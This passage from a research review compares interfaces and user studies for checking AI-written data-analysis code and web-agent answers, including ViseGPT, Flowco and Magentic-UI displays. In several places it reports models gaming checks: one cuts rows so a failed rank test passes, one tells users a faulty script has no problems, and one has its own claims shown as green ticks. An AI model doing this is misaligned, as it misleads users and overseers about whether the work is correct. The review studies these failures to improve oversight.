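Phasewise divides the task into three phases. The first shows the columns that the model selected as relevant, some assumptions about each one, and what the output should look like. The user can edit the assumptions, add a column the model missed, or open a column's summary statistics. The second phase is a plan in ordinary English, with checkboxes for optional steps. The third is the code, which runs immediately and which the user can also edit.

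Stepwise works on one subgoal at a time, such as cleaning a column or filtering rows. It shows the assumptions for that subgoal, waits for the user to accept or change them, and then writes and runs the code. It proposes the next subgoal only after that, so the user never sees the whole plan in advance.

Both systems pair each assumption with an action. For the refunds, a pair might read "`refund` has missing values – ignore them", and the owner could change it to "a blank means no refund – fill with 0". But she can't correct an assumption that the model uses without listing it.

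A side panel lets the user ask what a piece of code does, request a replacement for it, or run a side query on the data, such as how many refunds are blank in each region. None of this enters the main analysis unless the user copies it there. In the study, participants ran 82 side queries, asked 26 questions about code and generated replacement code 17 times. About three quarters of the side queries were attempts to understand the data.

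### What people missed

The 18 participants all knew Python and analysed data regularly. Each did two tasks with Phasewise, two with Stepwise and two with a chat baseline, for a total of 108 task episodes. The baseline also listed its assumptions and let participants inspect the intermediate tables, but they could change the analysis only by sending another message.

The researchers took six questions from the ARCADE benchmark and altered the tasks and data so that each had two problems the model would get wrong. One question asked for the most common tag for each theme in a list of anime. Each anime's themes were in one cell, separated by commas, and only the first was capitalized, so code that didn't standardize capitalization would treat the same theme as two. The researchers ran every task ten times on each system, and the model failed every time without help.

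Participants knew they had to find the model's mistakes. They had 15 minutes per task and told the experimenter when they thought the answer was right. If a problem remained, the experimenter gave a hint and the participant carried on, so each hint marks an error the participant had missed.

| 36 episodes per system | Chat baseline | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints after a wrong "finished" | 13 | 10 | 8 |
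| Tasks never solved | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average time on solved tasks | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |

In 31 of the 108 episodes (29%), people declared success while errors remained. The difference in the number of hints was in the direction the designers hoped for, but a difference this large would often arise by chance (p = .606). The times did not differ significantly either, and they are only rough because participants were thinking aloud.

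Participants using Stepwise needed the fewest hints but left the most tasks unsolved. The low hint count may partly reflect slow progress, because anyone who ran out of time before announcing an answer received no hint. The unsolved tasks are also weak evidence, since one participant accounted for three of the seven. With only 18 people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. A fall from 13 missed errors to eight would be useful, but a larger study would have to confirm it.

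The ratings showed clearer differences. Participants felt more in control with Stepwise (p = .001) and Phasewise (p = .004) than with the chat, and found it easier to step in and fix things. They also rated verification as easier with both (p = .016, right at the threshold the researchers had set), but they did not feel more successful. Kazemitabaar and colleagues say that future work should measure actual control, not just how much control people feel they have.

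Some comments suggest how an editable plan might help. One participant said that when the chat's assumptions were fixed, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". Another caught an error in a question about Korean dramas because Phasewise's column statistics included the genre "Unknown", and then changed the assumption about that column. A third asked about the unfamiliar function `fillna` and learned that the code was replacing missing values with the word "Unknown". The last two participants spotted the problem by looking at the data or asking about the code, and then made edits to fix it.

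Editing also caused problems. When someone changed an early step, the system regenerated all the later steps and dropped any edits to them. One participant discovered this only when an earlier correction had disappeared. Edited assumptions also sometimes seemed to have no effect, so users had to check whether the change had reached the code. Phasewise overwhelmed people more than the chat did (p = .008), and Stepwise users complained that they couldn't see what was coming.

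Several participants wanted to see a result first and correct it afterwards. One wanted to see the code even when the plan looked reasonable, because they expected the code to contain errors. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that an assistant should first attempt the whole task and then offer many places to intervene.

### People can also spoil a good plan

In the Kazemitabaar study the model was always wrong, so an edit had a fair chance of improving the result. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when some plans are already good. The researchers recruited 347 people online to work with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking travel. They analysed the 248 who remained after exclusions for reasons such as failed attention checks. About half could edit the agent's plan before it ran. The researchers scored the plans from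 1 to 5. Three of the original plans were flawed and three were perfect.

Editing helped with the worst plan, which combined two actions in one step and led the agent to leave out a transaction. Its average quality rose from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4, depending on the group. The agent never completed the task correctly with the original plan, but did so 10% to 13% of the time with edited plans. But editing made the three perfect plans worse, and their quality fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. On one of them, the rate of correct results dropped from 89–95% to 75–82%.

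For the three flawed plans, no more than 27% of any group judged the plan's trustworthiness correctly. Being able to edit the plan did not significantly improve this, and it increased mental demand and frustration. The tasks involved payments and travel bookings rather than data analysis, and people who know their own data may edit more sensibly than paid volunteers given an unfamiliar task. Still, a plausible plan seems to reassure people even when it is flawed.

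### Flowco: a graph that becomes the program

In Flowco, the user builds a dataflow graph and the model fills it in. Freund and colleagues designed it with three levels of detail for each box, namely a short label, a list of requirements and the code. The user can work at whichever level suits her. For the refunds, one box might contain the following (an invented example):

- **Label:** Average refund per order, by region
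- **Requirements:** The result has one row per region. An order with a blank refund counts as zero.

```python
def average_refund(orders):
    return orders["refund"].fillna(0).groupby(orders["region"]).mean()
```

Flowco goes through the graph in order. For each box, the model (GPT-4o by default) writes requirements based on the label and the requirements of the boxes before it, and then writes a function to meet them. Flowco runs the function and asks the model to repair syntax errors, crashes, and outputs of the wrong type. After three failed repairs, it offers a repair that can change the whole graph.

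Each function depends only on its inputs, so Flowco reruns a box only when its inputs or code change. If the user changes a box, the model revises the boxes that depend on it and has instructions to change as little as possible. The user can also lock a box, and the model then checks it against the change without editing it. Locking deals with the lost edits that annoyed Stepwise and Phasewise users.

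Flowco also lets users attach two kinds of check to a box. An assertion is a statement about the actual output, such as "the average is never negative". A unit test runs the box on made-up input, such as an empty table, to see whether it behaves as expected. Users write the checks in ordinary English or ask the model for suggestions, and the model turns them into code.

Freund and colleagues give an example in which an analyst named Alex wants to know how precise an average finch beak length is. The code draws many random samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and measures how much their averages vary. Alex adds an assertion that there should be at least 5,000 samples. It fails because the model's code drew only 1,000. Alex hadn't specified a number, and the resulting range of 10.49 to 10.64 millimetres looked reasonable. A Fix button then has the model correct the box and rerun everything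 after it.

The assertion worked because Alex had an expectation that the model's code didn't reflect. The owner could likewise check the refunds by asserting that each region's average multiplied by its number of orders equals its total refunds. With the faulty code, the North gives 15 × 3 = 45 against a true total of 30, so the assertion fails. But the model also writes the code for the assertion. If that code counts orders with the Pandas method `count`, which skips blanks, the result is 15 × 2 = 30 and the assertion passes. An assertion that the model suggests is even riskier because it may come from the same misreading as the code.

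### What the Flowco study measured

Freund and colleagues tried Flowco with 12 students, 11 of them in data or statistics courses. After a 12-minute video, each student spent seven minutes exploring a table about airline safety and another seven investigating whether fatal accidents in one period predict fatality rates in a later one. The students' graphs had five to ten boxes.

The Flowco study had no baseline, and the researchers did not score the answers for correctness. All 12 students said Flowco's output matched what they wanted, which shows only that they were satisfied. Two ran into code errors that Flowco couldn't repair. The researchers also helped when the system didn't work properly, which is reasonable in a first test but makes the reported successes harder to interpret.

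Three students said they trusted Flowco's code more than code straight from a chatbot. One said this was because Flowco checks that types match. Those checks catch some mistakes, such as a missing column, but they miss a mean that skips the blanks, because it has the right type. Flowco also doesn't check whether a statistical method suits the data. Freund and colleagues call such checks a critical line of future work. Students who trust the code because of the type checks could therefore rely on it too much.

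### Keeping a graph and a coding agent in step

*DataFlow-Harness* (He, Wong and colleagues, 2026) keeps one shared copy of the graph so that the model and the user don't end up working on different versions. The user can edit it by hand in a visual editor or ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to change it. The agent requests one specific change at a time, such as adding an operation or connecting two boxes, rather than rewriting a script. Before each turn, it fetches the latest version of the graph, including the user's edits.

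Before accepting a change, the system checks that the graph has no loops and that each box outputs the fields the next one needs. These checks would stop a Group box from using a column that an earlier box had removed. They would not catch a missing filter, and the researchers say that structural checks can't guarantee that a pipeline does the right thing.

The researchers tested the system on 12 tasks, most of which involved preparing text, such as filtering reviews or generating questions and answers. They ran each task ten times per method, using Claude Opus 4.7.

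| Method | Correct runs | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 91.7% | $0.95 |
| Script, with access to the platform's code | 94.2% | $0.46 |
| Graph, without written guidance | 83.3% | $0.32 |
| Graph, with written guidance (DataFlow-Harness) | 93.3% | $0.26 |

Building a graph did not make the agent more accurate. Without guidance, it did worse with a graph than with a script, often because it built a valid graph that followed the wrong procedure. Written instructions on how to combine the operations brought its accuracy back to about the level of the scripts, at a lower cost. The benefit to users is a graph they can inspect and change, but no one tested whether they find errors in it.

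Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong*, though for image generation. In ComfyUI, people connect boxes for image models and processing steps. The program refuses some bad connections but accepts others, such as a style add-on made for a different model, and the run can end with a plausible but wrong image. The researchers built a checker, ComfyTy, which compares what each box needs with what the other boxes provide and names any that clash.

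Ten people with at least three months' experience judged 12 prepared graphs, half with ComfyTy's report and half without. In both cases they saw the graph, a description of what it should do, and the output image or error message. They located the fault in 35.0% of the faulty graphs without the report and 87.5% with it. They picked a valid repair from a list 30.0% of the time without the report and 62.5% with it. The report didn't lead them to reject sound graphs.

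Without the checker's report, even experienced users who could see both the graph and the faulty image missed most of the faults. The report helped, but it can cover only faults that the checker detects. On real failures rebuilt from user reports, ComfyTy found 64 of 88 that crashed but only eight of 20 silent ones. It also can't detect when compatible boxes do something the user didn't intend. A similar checker for data analysis might flag a sort on a text column, but it wouldn't flag the sum of quantities in the November returns.

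### Branching on a canvas

*VisCanvas* (Ueno, Danzy and colleagues, 2026) records a user's line of inquiry as a graph, with each request and the chart it produces in boxes on a large canvas. The user can branch off from any chart, merge two charts into one, or ask for suggestions about what to look at next. If the user changes an earlier request, the charts that follow from it update.

Twenty graduate students in computer science used both VisCanvas and a chat interface with the same suggestions and chart editors. They explored a different dataset with each, for up to 20 minutes, and had to save at least four findings. With the chat, eight of the 20 followed a single line of exploration, compared with one on the canvas. The students also rated the canvas higher for following several directions at once (p = 0.01).

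Workload, ease and confidence hardly differed between the canvas and the chat. Students' confidence that their analysis was thorough averaged 5.8 out of 7 with the canvas and 5.75 with the chat. Fourteen students preferred the canvas for open-ended exploration, but for answering a specific question, ten preferred the chat and eight the canvas. The researchers counted a task as successful if the student created at least four charts, and they did not check whether the charts or findings were correct. Seeing two charts side by side might expose a contradiction between them, but the study can't show whether it did.

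### When a graph is worth the upkeep

Learning to use a graph seems easier than maintaining one. The students who used Flowco managed after a short video, including two who described themselves as not at all comfortable with Python. Two of the students expected that their own way of exploring data would make a graph messy. Freund and colleagues propose collapsible groups of boxes to address this but had not built them. Ueno and colleagues also expect people to have more trouble navigating a canvas as it grows.

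The case for a modular graph is strongest when an analysis has to run again. If the owner calculates her refunds every month, she can decide once that a blank means zero, lock that box, and keep an assertion that fails if next month's file uses 999 instead of a blank. For a question she asks only once, as analysts often do, she would have to build and check a structure she will never open again. A quick first answer, with the assumptions beside it for her to correct, would probably suit her better.

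The studies of Stepwise, Phasewise, Flowco and VisCanvas each lasted a few hours at most, so they can't show whether people keep a graph and its checks up to date for months. Any benefit from reuse would have to come from that long-term upkeep.

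## Do automatic tests shown on a chart work better than diagrams alone?

In Flowco, the user decides which checks to attach to a box. ViseGPT, a prototype by Zhu and colleagues, derives tests from the user's request, runs them after each step of the script and shows the results as green and red cells on a chart. In the ViseGPT study, people repaired 31 of 36 faulty scripts with these tests and 13 of 36 with an ordinary chat assistant. WaitGPT's advantage over plain code was far smaller, but the two studies measured different things. No study has compared the two kinds of interface directly. A model that misreads a request can also write tests that repeat the misreading.

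### From a request to a list of tests

Zhu and colleagues first interviewed eight people who used language models to write scripts for preparing data. Most only wanted to know whether a script did what they had asked, not to understand all of it. Six of the eight checked scripts by running them on test data. One pointed out that small datasets can miss unusual cases and large ones produce too much output to read.

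In ViseGPT, a language model (Llama 3.3 70B) writes the script. The model also extracts constraints from the request, which are statements that the resulting data must satisfy, and the system turns them into test cases. There are eight categories (the examples are invented):

| Category | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The kind of value | An amount is a number |
| Format | How a value is written | Dates look like 2026-11-05 |
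| Range | Limits on a number or on the length of a text | A rank lies between 1 and 5 |
| Order | How the values are sorted | Amounts run from high to low |
| Exception | Missing values | No amount is blank |
| Unique | Repeated values | Each order number appears once |
| Forbidden value | Values that must not occur | No status is "Returned" |
| Relation | How columns depend on each other | The total equals price times units |

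Fixed rules can decide many of these tests. For some tests of format, forbidden values and relations, the language model decides whether the data pass, so a green cell sometimes depends on the model's output rather than a fixed rule.

A parser splits the script into single steps, as in WaitGPT, and skips lines such as print statements that don't change the data. It can't handle loops or branches. The tests run on a dataset that the user uploads or that ViseGPT generates from the request. Uploading is safer because a generated dataset might contain no blank refunds, for example, and then a script that mishandles blanks would pass.

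### One constraint, from request to red cell

Zhu and colleagues describe a marketing specialist, Mary, whose sales file marks approximate amounts with a tilde, as in "~50". The version below is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a file has three amounts, 120, ~50 and 95, and the request is "Turn the amounts into numbers and add a running total." The model writes:

```python
orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv")
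orders["amount"] = pd.to_numeric(orders["amount"], errors="coerce")
orders["running_total"] = orders["amount"].cumsum()
```

The setting `errors="coerce"` makes Pandas replace anything it can't read as a number with a missing value, so "~50" is lost and the running total ends at 215 instead of 265. A diagram of the operations would still look reasonable, with three rows at every step.

From the request, ViseGPT could derive the constraint that an amount is a number and is never missing. It then draws a version of a Gantt chart, the kind of chart that project managers use for schedules. The steps run down the side, next to the matching lines of code, and the columns of data run across the top:

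| Step | `amount` | `running_total` |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Load the file | Red: "~50" is not a number | |
| 2. Convert to numbers | Red: one value is missing | |
| 3. Add the running total | Red: one value is missing | Red: one value is missing |

The bottom row shows the number of failed tests and the pass rate for each column. The user looks for the highest red cell, since that failure often causes later ones. Clicking it opens a panel that lists the tests for that column and shows its data at that step. Using a filter that shows only the values that failed, Mary found that they all began with a tilde.

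Mary can then attach a test report to her next message to the model. The report shows which test failed, which line of code was involved and what the data looked like. She added an instruction to remove the tilde and keep the number, and the new script did so. Without that instruction, the model could have passed the test by deleting the approximate orders.

A red cell can also come from a bad test. Mary hadn't specified a date format, so the model assumed two digits, two digits, then four digits. Her script wrote the year first, so the date column turned red even though the dates were correct. She corrected the test instead of the script. A less careful user might have sent the report to the model and had it rewrite correct code.

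### Where tests see more than a diagram, and less

A missing step has no box in a diagram, but a test can expose it because the test describes the result rather than the steps. Suppose the shop owner asks for her sales by region "without returned orders". The table below is based on ViseGPT's published design, not on a run of the prototype.

| Fault in the script | In a diagram | In tests drawn from the request |
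|---|---|---|
| No filter for returns | A box is absent | "No status is 'Returned'" fails |
| No removal of duplicates | A box is absent | "Each order number appears once" fails, if the model thinks of it |
| A join drops customer D's order | Four rows enter, three leave | Tests pass |
| Sum of units instead of amounts | The box names `units` | "Totals are positive numbers" passes |

The status column starts red because the file contains a returned order. In a correct script, it turns green after the filter. If the script has no filter, the column stays red, which is easier to notice than a missing box in a diagram.

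The lost order is the opposite case, because the tests can't detect a missing row. All eight categories describe the values in a column, and none of them counts rows. A tool that displayed row counts next to the test results would cover both faults.

### The debugging study

Zhu and colleagues recruited 18 students, who rated their experience with Pandas at 3.28 out of 5 on average. Each student received four sets of requirements, each with a faulty script, and had 15 minutes per script to find and correct the fault. They used ViseGPT for some scripts and a baseline for the others, which was a chat window with the same language model but no tests or chart. Nine students worked on each script with each tool.

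The paper gives success rates as percentages. The counts and totals here are computed from them.

| Fault in the script | Repaired with ViseGPT | Repaired with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A: text of the wrong length | 9 of 9 (100%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| B: missing boundary when grouping values | 9 of 9 (100%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| C: inconsistent upper and lower case | 5 of 9 (56%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| D: wrong rounding | 8 of 9 (89%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
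| **Total** | **31 of 36** | **13 of 36** |

The paper reports no significance test on these rates. By Fisher's exact test, the differences on B (p ≈ 0.009) and D (p ≈ 0.003) are unlikely to be due to chance, while those on A and C could easily be. ViseGPT users also finished A, B and D more than two minutes faster on average, but the times on C were almost equal (625 and 645 seconds).

In Task D, two participants using the baseline gave up after a single message because the chat assistant had told them the script had no problems and they saw none themselves. The assistant's assessment of its own code misled them, much as the written explanation had misled Alex.

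### The colour codes

In task C, the script had to rank five colours by their influence across a set of images. The data identified colours by codes, such as #FF0000 for red. Capitalisation doesn't matter in these codes, but the script treated #FF0000 and #ff0000 as two colours, so it ranked more than five. ViseGPT had derived from the request a test that every rank must lie between 1 and 5, and the script failed it.

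All nine ViseGPT users saw the failed test. Three worked out that the same colours appeared with different capitalisation and told the model to make it consistent, which fixed the script. The other six described the symptom, for instance that the rank column contained values above 5. The model often responded with a shortcut, such as keeping only the first five rows.

This shortcut is dangerous, as a smaller invented example with two colours shows. Blue has a score of 50. Red has 40 under one spelling and 30 under the other, so red should win with 70.

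| Rank | Faulty script | After cutting to two rows | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | #0000FF, 50 | #0000FF, 50 | #FF0000, 70 |
| 2 | #FF0000, 40 | #FF0000, 40 | #0000FF, 50 |
| 3 | #ff0000, 30 | | |
| "Ranks are 1 or 2" | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Cutting the table turns the red cell green but leaves the wrong winner. The error is now harder to find because its only visible sign is gone. A relation test requiring the scores to add up to the original 120 would have caught the shortcut, since the scores in the shortened table add up to only 90.

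ViseGPT therefore helped users more with finding errors than with repairing them. Five of the nine users eventually repaired the colour script, so at least two who had first described only the symptom must have found the cause later. In the early interviews, six of eight people had warned that describing an anomaly to a model often fails and can mislead it.

Agents that check their own work have the same difficulty. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), ten agents working on computing tasks detected 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired only 49% of the errors they detected.

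It's also unclear how much the test report contributes to a repair. Participants attached one to more than 60% of their messages, but nobody compared this with asking again without a report. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) made a similar comparison for code that had failed to run. It found that 14 of 20 runs retried with an error diagnosis gave the exact answer, compared with 10 of 15 fresh attempts without one. A failed test about the data should give the model more information than a crash does, but the colour task suggests that the user's explanation matters most.

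### What the study can't show

Participants in the ViseGPT study debugged scripts that were all faulty, so the study measured how well people repair code, not whether they can tell a good analysis from a bad one. It gives no false-alarm rate, although Mary's dates show that false alarms happen. The WaitGPT study included correct scripts, and nobody using the diagram rejected one.

The baseline had no tests, no chart and no view of the intermediate data, so the 18 extra repairs can't be credited to any one of these. A plain list of failed tests might have worked nearly as well. ComfyTy's report helped people locate faults without any new chart.

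The faults tested also suited the tool. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose common violations, such as wrong formats and ranges, that show up directly in the output. When an average is wrong or a year of data is missing, every value is still well formed. The participants also worked from prepared requirements, and a vague request would give the model less to turn into tests.

Seventeen of the 18 participants said ViseGPT's quick corrections increased their confidence in their changes. Three worried that errors could remain after every test passed. Another three wanted to follow a bad value through the script. In task D, sorting moved a wrong value of 20.5 from the middle of the column to the last row, and the chart didn't connect the two positions. WaitGPT doesn't trace single rows either, but Pandas Tutor does, using arrows.

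### Tests that repeat the mistake

In the November returns example, tests can fail to help. If the model reads "items" as units, it may write tests that require a non-negative whole number, and both the wrong answer (5) and the right answer (2) pass. If it also requires the answer to equal the sum of the quantity column, 5 passes, while 2 fails and turns red.

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous data-science tasks, shows how often models choose one interpretation without saying so. One task originally asked for a prediction of `count`, the number of rented bicycles. The researchers renamed that column `val_1`, added a decoy called `val_2` and asked for a prediction of "value". Across 51 such tasks, five agents chose the wrong column 39% to 63% of the time and never mentioned the ambiguity. The decoy columns contained the same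 values as the real ones in a different arrangement, so either column would have passed tests of type, range and format. Letting the agents ask one question recovered much of the lost performance, but they were poor at judging when to ask.

ViseGPT at least draws its constraints from the request rather than from the finished script. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write programs for general Python tasks, kept faulty programs whose faults were hard to expose, and asked the same models for tests. Tests written from the task description alone caught about 25% of the faults, while tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14%. When the models could see the code, adding the description helped by only about two percentage points, and asking them to reason step by step or double-check their tests didn't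 close the gap. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) describes how a model that sees a bug can take it for the intended behaviour and write a test that requires it.

Even 25% is low, and Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) explain why in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. They distinguished tests that only trigger a fault from tests that also detect it. Model-written tests triggered about a third of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%, because the expected answers in the tests were wrong. Hiding the code and having the model work out the expected answers from the description raised detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average. They had removed more than half of the faulty programs as too easy to catch, so the detection rate for everyday mistakes should be higher.

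ViseGPT's constraints mostly avoid wrong expected answers because they don't state exact answers. For example, the model can specify that there are five ranks without working out which colour comes first. However, many wrong results also satisfy that constraint.

Model-written tests can do much better in other settings. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), they detected 69% of 29 real bugs in Python projects when the model received relevant context, while the projects' existing tests detected 17.2%. The existing tests are a weak comparison, though, because they were general-purpose and not written to find these bugs.

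Users will take an all-green chart to mean that the analysis is correct, so it matters how often a passing test is right. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend software in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. Luo and colleagues found that when an agent's checks reported no error, the solution was correct 52% of the time. When the checks did report an error, they were right 93% of the time. These were programming and computing tasks, so the rates for data analysis may differ. The results suggest that a red cell is worth investigating, but that a green one is weak evidence that the analysis is correct.

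### Checks from outside the request

A different model could write the tests, but models tend to make the same mistakes. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that a coding agent's wrong fixes for a task were nearly identical from run to run. Seven tasks misled at least three of the four models tested, and 16 misled only one. A second model would help with tasks like those 16, but not with a request that most models misinterpret.

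Another approach is to check the script against the data. Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a system that inspects an agent's operations while it works. If the agent filters a column for "United States" and the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the step and returns the values it found. It does this only after listing every value in the column, because a value missing from a partial preview may still be in the data. Over 1,054 tasks, RADAR produced 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for the agent DS-STAR. Without its runtime checks and repairs, RADAR produced 377, so they account for much of the gain.

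Wrong transformations fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, but wrong scope or selection, such as using the wrong slice of the data, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. The data can show that a value doesn't exist, but not which rows the user had in mind. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) reports a similar limit for factory models. Eight checks, such as whether items disappear along the way, flagged 16 of 30 silent errors but missed those caused by misreading the specification.

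Checking the intermediate data also seems to help automatic reviewers. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* that general-purpose models for grading an agent's steps approved silent errors. One accepted a map that was missing a 5.5-kilometre zone the agent claimed to have drawn. A reviewer that could run its own code on the intermediate data did better, which supports ViseGPT's choice to test every step rather than only the result.

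Adding more generated tests doesn't easily solve the problem. *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance* (2026) examined 25 model-written tests for a football data pipeline. Nine added useful coverage, four duplicated existing tests and 12 contributed nothing. A user reading such a list may miss the one test that reveals a misreading.

The most independent test is one the user writes herself. ViseGPT lets her add and edit test cases, and three participants wanted to define new categories too. The shop owner, for example, could require the North's total to be 180 if she knows that figure from her bank statement.

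## Do process diagrams improve judgement or only confidence?

People who already know the correct figure, such as a shop owner with her sales on a bank statement, can check an assistant's answer directly. Others judge the answer partly by how the assistant reached it, and a diagram of the steps makes that easier. Ten of the 12 people who tried WaitGPT felt more confident with its diagram, but as a group they accepted a third of the faulty analyses.

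Studies of other kinds of AI output have looked more closely at whether seeing the process improves judgement, but their results seem to conflict. People who saw a flowchart of a web agent's steps missed most of its wrong answers, while people who saw a graph of a model's reasoning found the faulty step far more often than people who read plain text. Both results could be right, because a diagram seems to help when the mistake is in a step on the screen, and much less when every step looks sensible but the work depends on a bad assumption.

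### Checking a web agent's answers

Magentic-UI, an agent from Microsoft Research, answers questions by using a web browser and records its actions and screenshots. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 employees of a large technology company use it. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong figure. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

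The researchers then designed three shorter ways to present a finished task:

- A flowchart had boxes for the main actions, linked in order.
- A written summary had citations, phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- A specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed.

Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, used each design to judge three answers, two wrong and one right. The counts below are computed from the published percentages.

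| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on wrong answers | 39% (9 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Correct verdicts on right answers | 92% (11 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) | 100% (12 of 12) |
| Average time on a wrong answer | 427 seconds | 294 seconds | 542 seconds |

This is weak evidence against flowcharts. Each design had its own tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder. Each design also had only two wrong answers. Even ignoring these problems, a gap as wide as nine against 15 would occur by chance about one time in seven (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.14). People also spent the most time with the list of requirements and opened the agent's full record more often with it (eight times, against four for the flowchart and two for the citations), so the extra reading may have helped them more than the list did.

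The scoring also varied by design. Participants could answer that they had insufficient information. The researchers counted this response as correct for both wrong answers in the citation design, but for only one of the two in each of the other designs.

The researchers made all the displays by hand, based on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed the requirement as met. WaitGPT's diagram comes from the code, so it's less likely to repeat a false claim of this kind. A flowchart that a model draws from its own account would have the same weakness as the study's displays.

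### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the most useful parts of the three designs in a new interface and tested it on 12 other employees. The baseline was the agent's record of text and screenshots. The new interface added a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the evidence for it. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Each participant judged four answers with each interface and had about five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

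The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary, and then reduced slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. For example, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the baseline and 230 with the new interface. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, which the correction brings to −0.65. The minus sign means that the new interface was faster. The researchers treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

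Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the baseline interface to 77.1%, a gain below the usual threshold for a small effect (g = 0.18). The published averages imply that people rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that accuracy was lower with the baseline only because people also rejected two right answers.

Confidence changed more. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

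| Verdict | Baseline | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

With the baseline, people who accepted an answer were more confident if it was right. With the new interface, they were about equally confident either way, so their confidence no longer helped them decide whether to check again. The rise in confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer is large (g = 0.85), but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be almost nothing or very large. The confidence interval for the gain in speed includes zero.

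The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. As in the earlier displays, a tick meant only that the agent had reported meeting the requirement. One participant doubted the agent's reports of complete success because it seemed "100% confident" every time.

The study may also understate how much the interface can improve accuracy. Participants could use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which would make the two interfaces look more alike. People are less likely to do this extra checking in everyday use, as several participants admitted.

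### Finding the faulty step in a model's reasoning

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for diagrams. It studied how people check a language model's worked solutions to school maths problems, such as finding the area in square feet of a bathroom floor that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and 20 long.

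The researchers randomly assigned undergraduates to one of four formats and analysed the results of 125. The baseline was plain text. The other three formats were interactive: text, simplified code, and a graph that drew each quantity as a box, with lines for the calculations between them. All three had controls for stepping through the solution, a summary of the problem, and a colour for each variable.

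Each student judged ten solutions of four to seven steps, nine of which had a planted error. Students who thought a solution was wrong also had to name the faulty step.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Found the faulty step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
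| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Both accuracy measures were significantly higher with each interactive format than with plain text. The differences in time were not significant, nor were the differences in accuracy between the interactive formats. Interactive text did nearly as well as the graph, so the boxes and lines probably contributed less to the improvement than the features all three interactive formats shared, such as the colours and the summary.

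The verdicts are hard to interpret because nine out of ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. Students' success at finding the faulty step is better evidence, since a student can't name the right step just by being suspicious. But each person saw only one correct solution, so the study is weak evidence on whether the graph also leads people to reject correct solutions.

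The statistics need some caution too. The paper gives the same overall test result for accuracy, finding the faulty step, and time taken, which is probably a copying error, although the separate comparisons with plain text differ. The researchers also found no significant difference between formats within any of the nine error types. One of those types was a missing step, so this study can't settle whether graphs help people notice omissions.

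### The same graph, with and without a checker

In the ComfyTy study of image-generation diagrams, all participants saw the graph. Ma and colleagues found that people located more than twice as many faults when they also had the checker's report.

Six of the graphs contained a silent fault, and participants judged these without the report 30 times. They recognised that something was wrong 24 times but pointed to the right place only 11 times. They may have noticed the problem in the output image, which they could also see. The graph was on the screen throughout, but it often wasn't enough for them to find the cause.

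Median confidence rose here too, from 3 to 4 out of 5, but so did accuracy. People with the report gave the wrong location only three times, and rated their confidence at 3, 2 and 2. Three cases are too few to prove anything, but the opposite happened with the web agent, where people became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

The difference may come from how the two systems produced their marks. ComfyTy compares what each component needs with what the others provide, while the ticks on the web agent's work repeated the agent's own claims. The study provides less evidence about graphs themselves, since every participant used one. All the faults were also incompatibilities of the kind the checker looks for.

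### Why a reasonable process is reassuring

The argument against process diagrams is that they draw attention to a model's steps, which gives users another reason to accept a wrong answer. A user who can't check the answer herself asks whether the steps make sense, and a capable model's steps usually do, even when its answer is wrong.

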